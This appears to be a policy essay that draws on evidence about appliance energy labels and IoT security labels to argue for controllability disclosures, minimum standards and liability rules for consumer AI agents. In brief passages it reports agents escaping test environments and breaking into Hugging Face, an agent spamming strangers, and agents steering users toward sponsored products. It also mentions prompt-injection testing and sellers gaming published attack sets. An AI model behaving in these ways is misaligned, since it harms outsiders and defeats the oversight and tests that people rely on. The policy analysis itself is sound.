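A refund promise makes a label believable only where a false claim leaves evidence, such as a bank record. Energy labels can be checked more generally, because a laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use by a standard method. The result is a single number, and a lower number saves the owner money. If labels can make any market reward hidden quality, they should do so for appliances, so appliances are a good guide to the most that a label on agents could achieve.

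The EU has required energy labels on household appliances since the 1990s. They grade each model from A, in green, to G, in red. As appliances improved, models crowded into the top class, and the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above it. Meanwhile, minimum standards were removing the worst models. By 2014, manufacturers could no longer supply ordinary refrigerators graded below A+, so even the lowest remaining grade sounded excellent. In March 2021, the EU returned to a plain A to G scale for refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions, and set the classes so that almost no models earned an A at first. An unchanged refrigerator could go from A+++ to C.

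The United States has two labels. EnergyGuide is a compulsory yellow sticker showing a model's yearly energy use, its estimated yearly running cost at national average prices, and a scale comparing that cost with those of similar models. Energy Star, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1992, is a voluntary logo for products that qualify, with no figures on it. Few other countries put running costs on their labels, partly because energy prices vary, as Brocklehurst explains.

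### Which figures change people's choices

In *Nudging Energy Efficiency Behavior*, Newell and Siikamäki (2013) tested which parts of a label matter. They asked 1,217 US homeowners to imagine that their water heater needed replacing and to choose among three models, several times. No model was both the cheapest to buy and the cheapest to run. Each person saw one of 12 label designs, and the researchers calculated how much more people would pay up front to save a dollar in running costs over the heater's 13-year life. Someone who wanted only the lowest total cost would pay $1.

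A dollar saved in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, so the result depends on how heavily people discount the future. Newell and Siikamäki measured this separately by offering each person a hypothetical choice between $1,000 in a month and a larger sum in a year. The median discount rate was 11 percent. The table shows the results at people's own rates and at a uniform 5 percent, which is closer to the rates governments use.

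| What the label showed | Paid per dollar saved, at people's own rates | Paid per dollar saved, at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost only | $0.80 | $0.56 |
| Standard EnergyGuide | $1.04 | about $0.67 |
| EnergyGuide and Energy Star | $1.50 | $1.23 |

Of the plain facts on the label, the running cost in dollars had the largest effect. Adding the Energy Star logo led people to pay more for efficiency than it would save them. An EU-style letter grade, shown with a running cost, had a similar effect, perhaps because people learn at school to want an A. Logos and grades can therefore lead buyers to overvalue a quality as well as inform them about it.

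Some of the labels also showed carbon emissions, which mostly harm people other than the buyer. On average, people would pay about $12 to $18 to avoid a ton of carbon dioxide, when central estimates of the damage from a ton were $20 to $30. So they valued harm to others at between 40 and 90 percent of the estimated damage. In the earlier invented example, an informed buyer would choose the controllable agent at any value above 25 percent. But nobody in this experiment spent real money, and for about 15 percent of people the carbon figure made saving energy less attractive.

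Even a dollar figure can mislead buyers whose own costs differ from it. Running the same room air conditioner for a year costs about $28 in Washington State and $316 in Florida, but the EnergyGuide label gives one national figure. In *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?*, Davis and Metcalf (2014) had 2,440 people make hypothetical choices among air conditioners. Some saw the national label, and others saw one calculated for their own state. People who saw the state label chose more efficient models where running costs were high and less efficient ones where they were low. The average lifetime cost of the chosen model fell by about $10, with savings of $23 in the most expensive third of states and $7 in the cheapest third.

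Participants seem to have taken in little besides the dollar figure, which was in large print. Only 17 percent of those who had just seen a state label knew that it used their state's electricity price. People shown the national label made no detectable adjustment for local conditions, although the label carried a note that their costs would depend on their own rates and use.

An average figure for an AI agent would have the same fault. Someone who lets an agent manage a bank account can lose far more than someone who uses it to compare prices, and few users would work out the difference for themselves.

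### Buyers who look only for the logo

In real shops, many people ignore energy altogether. Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, studied roughly 137,000 refrigerator purchases by homeowners at a large US retailer between 2008 and 2011. The data didn't record what buyers had read, so Houde inferred it from sales. Buyers who consider running costs should choose more efficient models where electricity is expensive, and buyers who look for the logo should react when a model loses it. Many models lost it in April 2008, when the EPA tightened the requirement.

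| Household income | Considered energy costs | Relied on Energy Star | Did neither | What the logo was worth to those who relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The amounts in the last column are in addition to the energy savings from a typical certified model. These buyers may enjoy helping the environment, or they may assume that certified refrigerators are generally better made. The exact figures depend on a model that sorts shoppers into three types, and real shoppers presumably vary more than that.

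Houde estimates that buyers would have been about $5 to $12 better off each without Energy Star, if products and prices had stayed the same. One reason is that the logo leads some people to ignore the running cost on the yellow sticker. But most of the estimated loss comes from treating the logo's extra appeal as a mistake. Without that appeal, the loss is less than $3. A safety badge on an agent could have a similar effect if buyers who saw it stopped checking what the agent can spend.

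### How manufacturers responded

Labels can also help buyers who never read them, if manufacturers improve their products because other customers can compare models. *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, 1999) uses Sears catalogs to follow the appliances on sale from 1958 to 1993. It measures how strongly the efficiency of the models on offer responds to energy prices, on a scale where 1 is the response theory predicts if those models suit a typical cost-conscious buyer. For room air conditioners, the response was close to zero before labels became compulsory and about 1.2 afterward. For gas water heaters, it rose from 0.3 to 0.6, although these estimates are imprecise.

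This is what one would expect if efficiency had been hidden from buyers. Before the label, an efficient air conditioner looked much like any other but cost more to make. However, manufacturers of central air conditioners responded strongly to energy prices years before those products had labels. Newell and colleagues speculate that buyers take more care over such a large purchase. In the early 1980s, the response rose sharply for room units but changed little for central ones, so labels probably explain at least part of the rise.

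A pass-or-fail label gives manufacturers a target but little reason to go beyond it. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, plotted the efficiency of full-size refrigerators on the US market from 2003 to 2011. Most models were at one of two points, the legal minimum or the Energy Star line. In 2008, the EPA moved that line from 15 to 20 percent below the maximum legal electricity use, and manufacturers quickly brought out models that used 20 percent less. Few models beat the line by much unless a stricter requirement was coming. Still, the share of models that reached the line grew over time.

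Manufacturers and retailers earned more from efficiency that buyers could see. Certified models sold for 1 to 6 percent more than comparable ones, or about $14 to $84 on a $1,400 refrigerator. They also tended to be fancier. A quarter of the models that met the 2008 requirement had a stainless steel finish, compared with 9 percent of those that never qualified, so someone who only wanted low electricity bills might have had to pay for the finish too. Houde, in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, warns that a pass-or-fail certificate can crowd out higher quality and make it easier to charge different customers different prices.

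A scale with several grades gives manufacturers more than one target, but buyers may notice only the top grade. Houde cites a study of Swiss cars, graded from A to G, in which only the A-rated cars sold at a premium.

### Certificates for products that didn't exist

For most of Energy Star's history, manufacturers certified products by sending the EPA a list of models that met the requirement. In 2010, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tested this system by inventing companies and submitting 20 fictitious products. Energy Star certified 15 of them, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock and a supposed air cleaner that was a space heater with a feather duster attached. Two of the invented companies received inquiries from real businesses that had found them on the list of Energy Star partners.

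The GAO's test showed that fraud was easy but didn't measure how common it was. Afterward, the EPA began requiring independent testing and outside certification for some products, according to Houde, and manufacturers complained about the burden.

In the EU, manufacturers grade most of their own products, and national authorities are responsible for checking them. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2020 that non-compliance was still a significant problem. It cited estimates that 10 to 25 percent of products broke the rules on labels or minimum standards, and that this reduced the expected energy savings by about a tenth. Even the higher estimate is well below the error rates that researchers found in app privacy labels. The comparison is rough, but a false energy grade is easier to expose than a false privacy label, because a competitor can buy the product and test it.

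Running a trusted label also costs money, and governments can lose interest in paying. The first Trump administration proposed funding Energy Star through a fee on manufacturers, but Houde calculates that buyers would bear almost all of it through higher prices. American Action Forum's *The Competitive Effects of Energy Star* cites a New York Times report that the EPA planned to close the program under the second Trump administration. EnergyGuide is more secure because the law requires it and a different agency, the Federal Trade Commission, runs it.

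### Why governments also set minimum standards

Minimum standards protect people who ignore labels. Houde estimates that 27 to 45 percent of refrigerator buyers considered neither energy costs nor the Energy Star logo. Standards also protect people who pay to run appliances they didn't choose. Newell and Siikamäki cite research in which renters were 1 to 10 percentage points less likely than homeowners to have Energy Star appliances, presumably because landlords buy the appliances and tenants pay the bills. Finally, standards reduce pollution, which buyers have little reason to consider.

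Newell and colleagues estimate that in the years before new US efficiency standards took effect in 1990, the average efficiency of room air conditioners and gas water heaters on sale improved about 2 percent a year faster than it would have without them. This seems to have happened mainly because the worst models disappeared.

The best evidence against relying on bans comes from two randomized experiments on light bulbs. In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) tested whether people bought inefficient incandescent bulbs only because they overlooked the running costs. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials, information raised the value people placed on an efficient fluorescent bulb by $2.30. Many participants still preferred incandescents. Allcott and Taubinsky concluded that a moderate subsidy of about $3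 a bulb could leave people better off, but that poor information and inattention alone did not justify a ban.

These people resemble the informed shopper in the earlier example who dislikes approval prompts and would lose from a ban on the basic agent.

Standards don't always make products worse or more expensive. *Do Energy Efficiency Standards Hurt Consumers?* examines US appliance sales and suggests that standards for clothes washers led to faster innovation and falling prices. The washers also became more convenient and took up less space.

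Standards and labels support each other. A standard raises the minimum efficiency of appliances on the market, and a label gives manufacturers a reason to exceed that minimum. Energy Star sets its threshold as a percentage of the legal maximum and relies on the same measurements as the standards, so a label costs less where a standard already exists.

### A label that also grades repairs

Since 20 June 2025, new smartphones and tablets in the EU have carried a label that grades energy efficiency from A to G, and both repairability and resistance to drops from A to E. The label also shows how long the battery lasts on one charge and how many charges it can take before its capacity falls below 80 percent.

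Repairability has no natural unit, so the EU scores it on six factors, including the tools a repair requires, the supply of spare parts and the length of software support. Minimum standards took effect on the same day as the score. For example, batteries must keep at least 80 percent of their capacity after 800 charges, and manufacturers must supply important spare parts for seven years after they stop selling a model.

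Even the energy grade is open to interpretation. Apple said in 2025 that its iPhones qualified for an A but that it had labeled them B because another laboratory might interpret the test method differently. Few companies would voluntarily choose a lower grade, and one with a weaker reputation to protect might claim the A despite the same doubt.

### From kilowatt-hours to control

Several parts of controllability can be measured, such as a spending cap in dollars, the time a stop command takes to work in seconds, and the period when an undo function is available in days. Combining these into a single grade would require weighting a slow stop command against a short undo period, much as the repair score weights tools against spare parts, and any set of weights would suit some users badly.

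Money is the obvious common unit, since a dollar figure worked well for water heaters. In the earlier example, one agent does something badly wrong in one month out of 100 and the other in one month out of 500. If the average failure costs $300, the expected loss is $36 a year with the careless agent and $7.20 with the careful one. A shopper could add the expected loss to each agent's subscription price and compare the totals.

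These figures are hard to produce for agents. A refrigerator uses electricity all the time, so a laboratory can measure its consumption in a short test, but an agent's serious failures are rare. In 1,000 months of simulated use, testers would expect ten failures from the careless agent and two from the careful one, and chance could easily narrow that gap. The average cost of a failure is even more uncertain, because one deleted database can cost more than hundreds of wrong purchases, and some losses, such as 15 years of family photographs, can't be priced.

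A refrigerator's design is also fixed when it leaves the factory, whereas an update can make an agent's grade wrong overnight.

Appliance owners also keep the savings from efficiency, while some of the benefit of a controllable agent goes to people who receive its messages or are on the same waitlists. In the water heater experiment, information about carbon emissions influenced choices less than running costs did. Buyers reading a label on an agent would probably also give more weight to whatever protects their own money.

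Tests of agents are also easier to game. In 2010, some refrigerators lost their Energy Star certification because a flawed test had made their electricity use look too low. A better test could correct that error, but attackers, unlike electricity, adapt to the test. In the browsing experiment, a good score against fixed attack texts was a poor guide to how an agent would fare against attackers who adapt. If a badge required such a score, sellers of agents might work on the published attacks until they just passed, much as refrigerator makers just met the energy threshold. Testers could keep changing the attacks, but then scores from different years would not be comparable.

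Spending caps are much better suited to this kind of certification. A tester can tell the agent to buy something above the cap, try again with a deceptive web page, and see whether the payment goes through. If software outside the AI model enforces the cap, the seller has little to gain from training the model for the test.

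## Security labels on connected devices

A security camera can become unsafe years after it is sold, when someone finds a flaw in its software. Its owner then depends on the maker for an update. In this respect, cameras, routers and smart speakers resemble AI agents more than refrigerators do. Buyers also can't judge the security of these devices in the shop. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of the online material for 270 connected devices that found little information about their security.

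An insecure device can also harm people who never bought it. In 2016, attackers hijacked home routers and cameras to build Mirai, a botnet, or network of devices under one attacker's control. Its attack left much of the internet inaccessible on the US East Coast, according to *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, a page by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. A hijacked camera can keep filming normally, so its owner may never find out.

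### What a security label is worth to buyers

Johnson and colleagues asked 2,918 UK adults to make 20 imaginary purchases each. Participants could each time buy nothing or pick one of three versions of a product, which differed in price, features and whether they carried a security label. Each person saw only one of seven labels. The most persuasive label combined a security icon with promises of a long period of security updates and no sharing of personal data with other companies.

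| Product | Basic price | Extra for the most persuasive label | Extra for better features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security camera | £100 | £42 | £48 |
| Smart TV | £351 | £91 | £148 |
| Smart thermostat | £160 | £49 | £57 |
| Wearable | £70 | £25 | £34 |

Except on televisions, people valued this label nearly as much as better features. The premium for cameras is slightly above £40, the largest price difference between the cameras on offer, so it lies outside the range of prices people chose between. Part of each premium was also for privacy rather than security.

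Some unflattering labels helped sellers in this experiment. A label that revealed a short update period and data sharing roughly doubled the odds that someone would choose a device over one with no label. So did a D on a scale from A to G. Only a G made people less likely to choose a device, and the effect was clear only for cameras. People who saw the bad label never saw a better one, so some may have taken any label as a good sign.

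Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, found the opposite when people could compare labels. The researchers told US participants they could earn a discount coupon for a forthcoming $60 device. Participants then chose repeatedly between a large coupon for a less secure version and a smaller coupon for a more secure one. They believed the researchers would honor one of these choices, picked at random, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully. The device was actually fictitious, and everyone received $10.

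In the first round, 130 people valued automatic security updates at about $12, compared with no updates. In the second round, 50 people compared three smart speakers: one with good practices in five areas of security and privacy, one with bad practices in the same areas, and one with no information. On average, they would pay $38 more for the good speaker than for the bad one, and $34 more than for the speaker with no information. But they would pay $23 more for the speaker with no information than for the bad one. These amounts don't add up, perhaps because the choices stopped at a difference of $45. Fifteen of the 50 explained that they would expect an unlabeled speaker to be much like others on the market.

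Unraveling, in which sellers disclose one after another until only the worst stay silent, stops if buyers assume that a device without a security label has average security. Disclosing that a $60 speaker is insecure would lower its value to these buyers by $23, so its maker will stay silent unless the law requires disclosure. Buyers of AI agents may well assume the same about an agent whose safety field is blank.

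People usually exaggerate what they would pay when no money is at stake, but these two studies don't show by how much. The good label was worth 56 percent of the speaker's price to people who thought a coupon was at stake, compared with 26 to 42 percent of the product's price in Johnson's hypothetical purchases. The samples probably explain some of this difference, because in the second round Emami-Naeini and colleagues kept only people who were interested in buying a speaker and had answered every question about the labels correctly. People may also be more willing to give up part of a coupon than to spend cash. When Tsai's shoppers used their own credit cards, they paid only about 4 percent more for privacy, though they had no chance to pay much more.

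The evidence from real sales is encouraging but inconclusive. *IoT Market Dynamics* (Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2024) found that affordable devices seemed to sell better when relevant security and privacy information was available at the point of purchase. The study could not establish the cause, and makers who publish such information may also be better at marketing.

People who want detailed security labels can find them too detailed in use. In *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 500 participants compare products using four label designs. Participants first expected the labels with the most information to help them most, but moved toward simpler ones after using the labels. This resembles the feature fatigue that buyers of media players experienced.

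### Four public schemes in late 2026

| Scheme | Type | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme | Voluntary label, compulsory for Wi-Fi routers | Four levels, from basic safeguards to a simulated attack | 897 products listed in November 2026, including archived ones |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Voluntary logo | Sufficient protection against attack | Still approving administrators in August 2026 |
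| UK product security rules | Minimum standard | No universal default passwords, a stated update period | In force since April 2024 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Minimum standard | Security requirements for hardware and software, reporting of flaws | Reporting since September 2026, main duties from December 2027 |

Singapore launched its security labelling scheme for connected devices in 2020. For Level 1, a maker must avoid universal default passwords, keep the software updated and give people a way to report flaws. Level 2 adds the other compulsory parts of a European standard for consumer devices. According to the Cyber Security Agency's *CLS(IoT) Scheme Specifications* (2025), both levels rely on the maker's own declaration that the device complies. A laboratory reviews the supporting documents but doesn't test the device. At Level 3 the laboratory also scans the device's software for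 known flaws, and at Level 4 testers try to break in.

This is stricter than the app stores' privacy labels, since someone reads the evidence. Germany, Japan, South Korea and the UK have agreements with Singapore that spare makers some or all of a second assessment. Products that comply with the UK rules get a simplified route to Level 1, which suggests the UK rules are roughly as demanding as that level.

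The United States has made much less progress, and no product with its Cyber Trust Mark seems to have reached shops. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for the mark in 2024 and relies on private organizations to run the program. Its first choice as lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025 after the FCC's chairman examined its connections to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). The FCC named a replacement in April 2026. In August it conditionally approved two more administrators and invited further applications, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026).

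The UK chose a short list of requirements instead of a label. It banned default passwords such as "admin" and "12345" and made companies more open about how long a device will receive updates, according to the government's *UK setting global benchmark on cyber standards boosting growth and protecting consumers*. A maker may still promise updates for only a short period if it says so.

The EU's rules are the broadest. Since 1 August 2025, wireless devices that connect to the internet have had to meet basic security requirements. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers have also had to report certain flaws and incidents since 11 September 2026, and the Act's core obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to *National legislation complementing CRA regulation adopted*, a note by the Finnish law firm Dittmar & Indrenius. The Act also covers software, including browsers and operating systems,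 according to *Cyber Resilience Act, CRA* by Finland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-FI).

### Why some governments moved to minimum standards

Even a good voluntary label can achieve little. Finland launched one in 2019, with outside testing and yearly reviews, but only 27 devices ever earned it, according to a government bill published by Eduskunta, the Finnish parliament. About 40 percent of applications failed because of shortcomings in the product. Finland closed the scheme in summer 2025, partly because new EU rules were making similar requirements compulsory.

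The failure rate may be more informative than the low uptake. Applying was voluntary, so the makers who applied presumably expected to pass, and many were wrong about their own products. According to the bill, this is partly because supply chains are long and components come from many sources. Sellers who build agents on another company's model have the same difficulty.

In Singapore, uptake was much higher, but mostly at the lowest level. Of the 176 labels issued by July 2022, 148 were at Level 1, according to the Atlantic Council (2022), a US think tank. Many were for routers, which could not be sold without at least a Level 1 label. Few makers had gone further by then, although the higher levels should have given them a reason to. The scheme had grown to 870 products by February 2026, and some makers now aim higher, including TP-Link, which received a Level 4 label for a router in November.

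Singapore will raise the minimum label for routers from Level 1 to Level 2 by the end of 2027, according to MDDI's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026), a factsheet from the digital ministry. The ministry considers Level 1 too weak against attacks on encryption, logins and stored data. It also cites a global operation in 2025 that found a botnet had infected more than 2,700 devices in Singapore, including routers. The government is considering the same minimum for internet-connected cameras, according to Rajah & Tann's *Singapore outlines wholistic plan to strengthen cybersecurity framework*. The new minimum will demand more of makers but add little checking, because Level 2 still involves no independent test of the device.

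Little is known about whether minimum standards work for connected devices. In February 2025, six months before the EU's rules for wireless devices took effect, NCSC-FI reported that the best-selling connected devices in Finland did not meet all of them. Authorities can take products that break the rules off the market. No study seems to have measured how many products comply with the UK rules, or whether hijackings have fallen since 2024. A fair test would compare infection rates for models released before and after the rules, in the UK and in a country without them. Any effect would appear slowly, because old cameras and routers stay in homes for years.

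### Labels for products that change after sale

A security label needs an end date, unlike an energy grade. Singapore's labels last as long as the maker provides security updates, up to three years, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore announces IoT cybersecurity labeling scheme*. CSA's *Ezviz CS-TY1* lists a camera whose Level 2 label was issued in November 2023 and expired at the end of 2025. A buyer in December 2025 had a labeled camera for a few weeks at most. After that, the agency no longer vouched for the camera's security, though the expiry itself didn't make it unsafe.

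The date when updates end may be more useful to a buyer than a grade. It is easy to understand and to check later, and it stays true on a box that has spent a year in a warehouse. Johnson's most persuasive label included such a date.

Three years would be far too long for an agent. Comet apparently gained its approval prompt for purchases within months of its release, so even a label issued the same year could have left it out, to the seller's disadvantage. A seller can also replace the underlying model overnight. When Emami-Naeini and colleagues offered a choice between manual and automatic updates, 32 percent of participants preferred manual ones, mainly because they wanted control or distrusted what companies might install. Subscribers to an agent that runs on the seller's servers rarely have that option.

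If the label lapsed with every update until the product was retested, sellers would have a reason to delay repairs, including fixes for prompt injection flaws. It would be better to exempt small security fixes and require a new check when the seller changes the model, the default approval settings or the accounts the agent can reach. A new model is the hardest case, because it may be both the best available defense against injection and the change most likely to alter how the agent behaves. The seller could keep the label for a few weeks while testers repeat their work, with a notice that the new version is still under review. This would be easier for agents than for cameras, because an agent's label can appear in the app and change on the same day as the product.

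### Paying to protect strangers

The labels in both experiments mostly described benefits to the owner, such as keeping personal data private. Neither experiment offered a device that was safer only for other people, so the premiums don't measure what buyers would pay to protect others. Vetrivel and colleagues suggest that consumers may undervalue security because much of the harm from a hijacked device falls on third parties.

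Automatic updates keep intruders out of the owner's home and also make the device harder to recruit into a botnet, so people who pay $12 for their own safety also protect others, even if they don't intend to. But some features help only outsiders. Suppose 100,000 hijacked cameras do $1 million of damage, or $10 each, and that limiting how much traffic a camera can send would prevent it for $1 each. The limit is well worth its cost, but it does almost nothing for the buyer, so a label would persuade few people to pay for it.

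Default passwords were a good place for governments to start. Mirai spread largely by trying common factory passwords, and giving each device its own password costs the maker little and hardly bothers the owner. A ban on shared passwords can therefore prevent a lot of harm to strangers without making the product noticeably worse.

Some controls on agents, such as a spending cap or an undo function, protect the user, who therefore has some reason to pay for them. Others, such as a limit on how many people an agent can contact or a signature that identifies it to websites, mainly protect other people. When an OpenClaw agent sent hundreds of unsolicited messages, its owner was embarrassed at worst, while the recipients had to deal with the messages. A limit on messages to strangers is much more like the password ban than identification is, because few people need an agent to write to a hundred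 new contacts in an hour, whereas identification can keep the user out of shops that block agents.

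## Which rules for consumer agents fit the evidence

A limit on messages to strangers will probably have to come from a rule, since the agent's owner gains so little from such a limit. As of December 2026, most of the law that covers consumer agents predates them. It deals mainly with misleading claims and unfair terms, and hardly at all with whether a stop button works. Newer proposals go further, but they mostly address agents that act against their users' interests rather than agents that harm other people.

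### The law in December 2026

The most detailed proposal is the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which US Senator Mark Warner released as a draft in June and introduced on 21 July. It would give users of any online platform with more than 50 million US customers the right to let an agent shop, post or change settings for them, on the same terms as if they acted themselves. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to use this access.

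The June text from Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), also gives agents duties toward their users. An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must keep real-time records that the user can see on request, and it must not use personal data for advertising. No contract or consent form can waive these duties, and the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

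Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out two gaps in the bill. It doesn't settle who bears the loss when a registered agent does something its user never authorized. It also doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser, which is how Comet shops on Amazon, so the product behind the best-known dispute over agents might never have to register.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and its prospects look poor. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) reports that by 1 October a Republican objection had blocked another Warner bill, on AI safety. That week Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, promoted a plan to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says his position is at odds with much of his party and the White House.

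The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, thinks existing law is enough for now. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that he said in September that companies are responsible for what their agents do and that "audit trails tell the real story". The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, covering agents' safety controls and incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. In the worst incident, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Those agents were not consumer products, so the incident is better evidence of how badly agents can harm outsiders than of what consumers are buying.

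Ferguson argued that nobody would blame a tool for following instructions. By that reasoning, a company can't blame its own agent. But with a consumer agent, the customer gives the instructions, so the same reasoning could leave her responsible for a purchase she never wanted. The appeals court in the Comet case also treated the agent as the user's tool.

Britain also relies on existing law, but its regulators have explained in more detail what that law requires. In March, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. These businesses are as responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if another company built it, and risk fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. On 30 October, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four regulators,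 published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which sets out how existing rules apply to agents that work for consumers. The regulators followed this with a letter to ministers on 16 November, complaining that not all companies had approached them "early or open[ly]" (Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

The first big test came on 24 November, when Meta launched Muse in the UK. That day, the CMA (2026) told sellers of personal agents to explain the risks and limitations at sign-up. Consumers must also be able to control easily what the agent can access and how much it does on its own, and the contract should not contain surprising terms about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had made its terms fairer after several weeks of talks with the CMA. An individual shopper could not have achieved that, but fairer terms don't ensure that a stop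 command works.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring controllability, but not for most consumer agents. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and that they are aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. It applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, and not to an agent that buys groceries. Article 50 applies more widely and requires AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. This helps strangers who receive an agent's messages more than it helps consumers choosing between agents.

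The European Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act, which *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, expected in the third quarter of that year. Any proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so it won't bind sellers for some time. CERRE finds that current EU consumer law assumes a human buyer. For example, consumers have to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges them to pay, and it is unsettled whether an agent can do that for them. The law protects people from manipulative web design but gives their agents no equivalent protection from prompt injection.

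### When buyers can't see control

The CMA's statement starts from the problem of hidden quality, in that suppliers "will always have far more information" than their customers. Its remedy is to make sellers explain risks and limitations. A seller could comply by stating that agents make mistakes, but the case of OpenClaw suggests that such a warning would do little. Amateurs kept using OpenClaw even though its own maker told them to stay away.

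The labels that did change purchases, such as the green boxes beside shops and the running costs of water heaters, let people compare products. An information rule for agents should therefore require every seller, or at least every large one, to show the same few test results where people sign up. If disclosure were voluntary, sellers with poor results would not publish them.

Warner's register could make this problem worse. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, calls it a registry for "trusted AI agents". But the June draft lets the FTC accept a provider's own declaration and gives the FTC or a certifier up to 180 days to evaluate it, so an agent could apparently be listed as trusted for six months before anyone checked it. Many iPhone owners wrongly believed that Apple had verified its privacy labels, and people would trust an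 official register even more. The simplest fix is to list a provider publicly only after its evaluation is complete.

### When control is a nuisance

Better information won't make people want a control that they find more trouble than it's worth. Engineers and designers can do the most about this, and regulators can influence it mainly through the default setting.

The CMA encourages customers to check an agent's settings when they sign up and regularly afterward. It and the data protection regulator also remind them that they can start in the most limited mode. This is good advice, but most people will probably ignore it, just as most iPhone owners seem to have left the tracking setting alone until apps had to ask permission to track them. Default settings will therefore protect more people than settings they have to look for.

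A regulator would be mistaken to write that default into law. A rule adopted in July 2026 might well have named approval prompts as the safe choice for coding agents, which would have prevented Anthropic from replacing them in August with a check that, according to Anthropic's evidence, stops far more of the dangerous commands. A more durable rule would let sellers choose any default but require them to show that it stops at least as many unwanted actions as the other modes they offer. The comparison has to include real people answering the prompts.

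When an agent has to ask the user, the threshold for asking matters more than the number of questions. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that UK regulators want businesses to define clearly when a machine must defer to a person. Consumers seem to want something similar, since two-thirds of likely users in one survey said they would use a safeguard that refers only larger transactions to them.

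### When other people bear the harm

Labels and smoother designs give buyers little reason to pay for protecting strangers. That leaves minimum standards and liability, which suit different kinds of harm.

Liability works by making the seller's costs include the damage. In the earlier example with harm to outsiders, the basic agent produced a surplus of 1 dollar a month but did 2 dollars of harm to other people, while the controllable agent produced a surplus of 50 cents. If the victims recover a share r of their losses from the seller, the surplus from the basic agent falls to

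1 − 2r.

The controllable agent becomes the better deal once r is above 0.25, so liability can change the market even if most victims recover nothing. But if victims recover only a tenth of their losses, the basic agent's surplus is still 80 cents, and buyers keep choosing it.

Whether victims recover a quarter of their losses depends on how the harm is spread. A company that loses a day's business to a runaway agent has lawyers and enough at stake to sue. Someone who gets ten unwanted messages has lost only a few minutes and won't sue. Liability therefore suits large losses with few victims, and minimum standards suit small losses spread over many. Victims also have to find out whose agent it was, which is hard when the agent looks like an ordinary visitor to a website. Requiring agents to identify themselves would make liability more useful, but it would be fair to buyers only if shops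 then needed a good reason to turn their agents away. Warner's bill combines identification with this protection by giving registered agents a right of access.

The rules also have to make clear which company pays. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds important gaps in liability, especially for the companies that develop the underlying models. A victim could spend years establishing whether the model or the product around it was at fault. It would be simpler to let the victim claim from the company that sold the agent, which could then recover part of the money from the model's developer under their contract. The seller chose the model, the permissions and the defaults, and the CMA already takes this approach to businesses that deal with customers through an agent bought from another company.

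A minimum standard should start with controls that cost little and never interrupt users: a stop command that works from any device, a log, a spending cap enforced by software outside the model, and undo wherever the action allows it. These controls would add little of the friction that makes some shoppers prefer the basic agent, so the standard would avoid most of the loss that a ban on basic agents causes in the earlier example.

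These four controls don't protect outsiders equally. A stop command can end a flood of messages and a log helps trace who sent them, but a spending cap protects only the user. The argument for requiring a cap is that buyers can't tell a real one from an instruction the model may ignore. To protect outsiders, the standard also needs the limit on messages to strangers. Warner's bill leaves most of this out. It bans foreseeable harm to the user and requires agents to act with ordinary care, but it doesn't say whether strangers could rely on that requirement.

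### When the agent works for its seller

An agent can have a fully working stop button, log and approval prompt and still steer its user toward sponsored products. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) reports that companies are not required to disclose such conflicts of interest and have no standard way to do so. It recommends a duty of loyalty for consumer agents, particularly in finance and healthcare. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* argues that policymakers have to decide whether agents must primarily represent their users.

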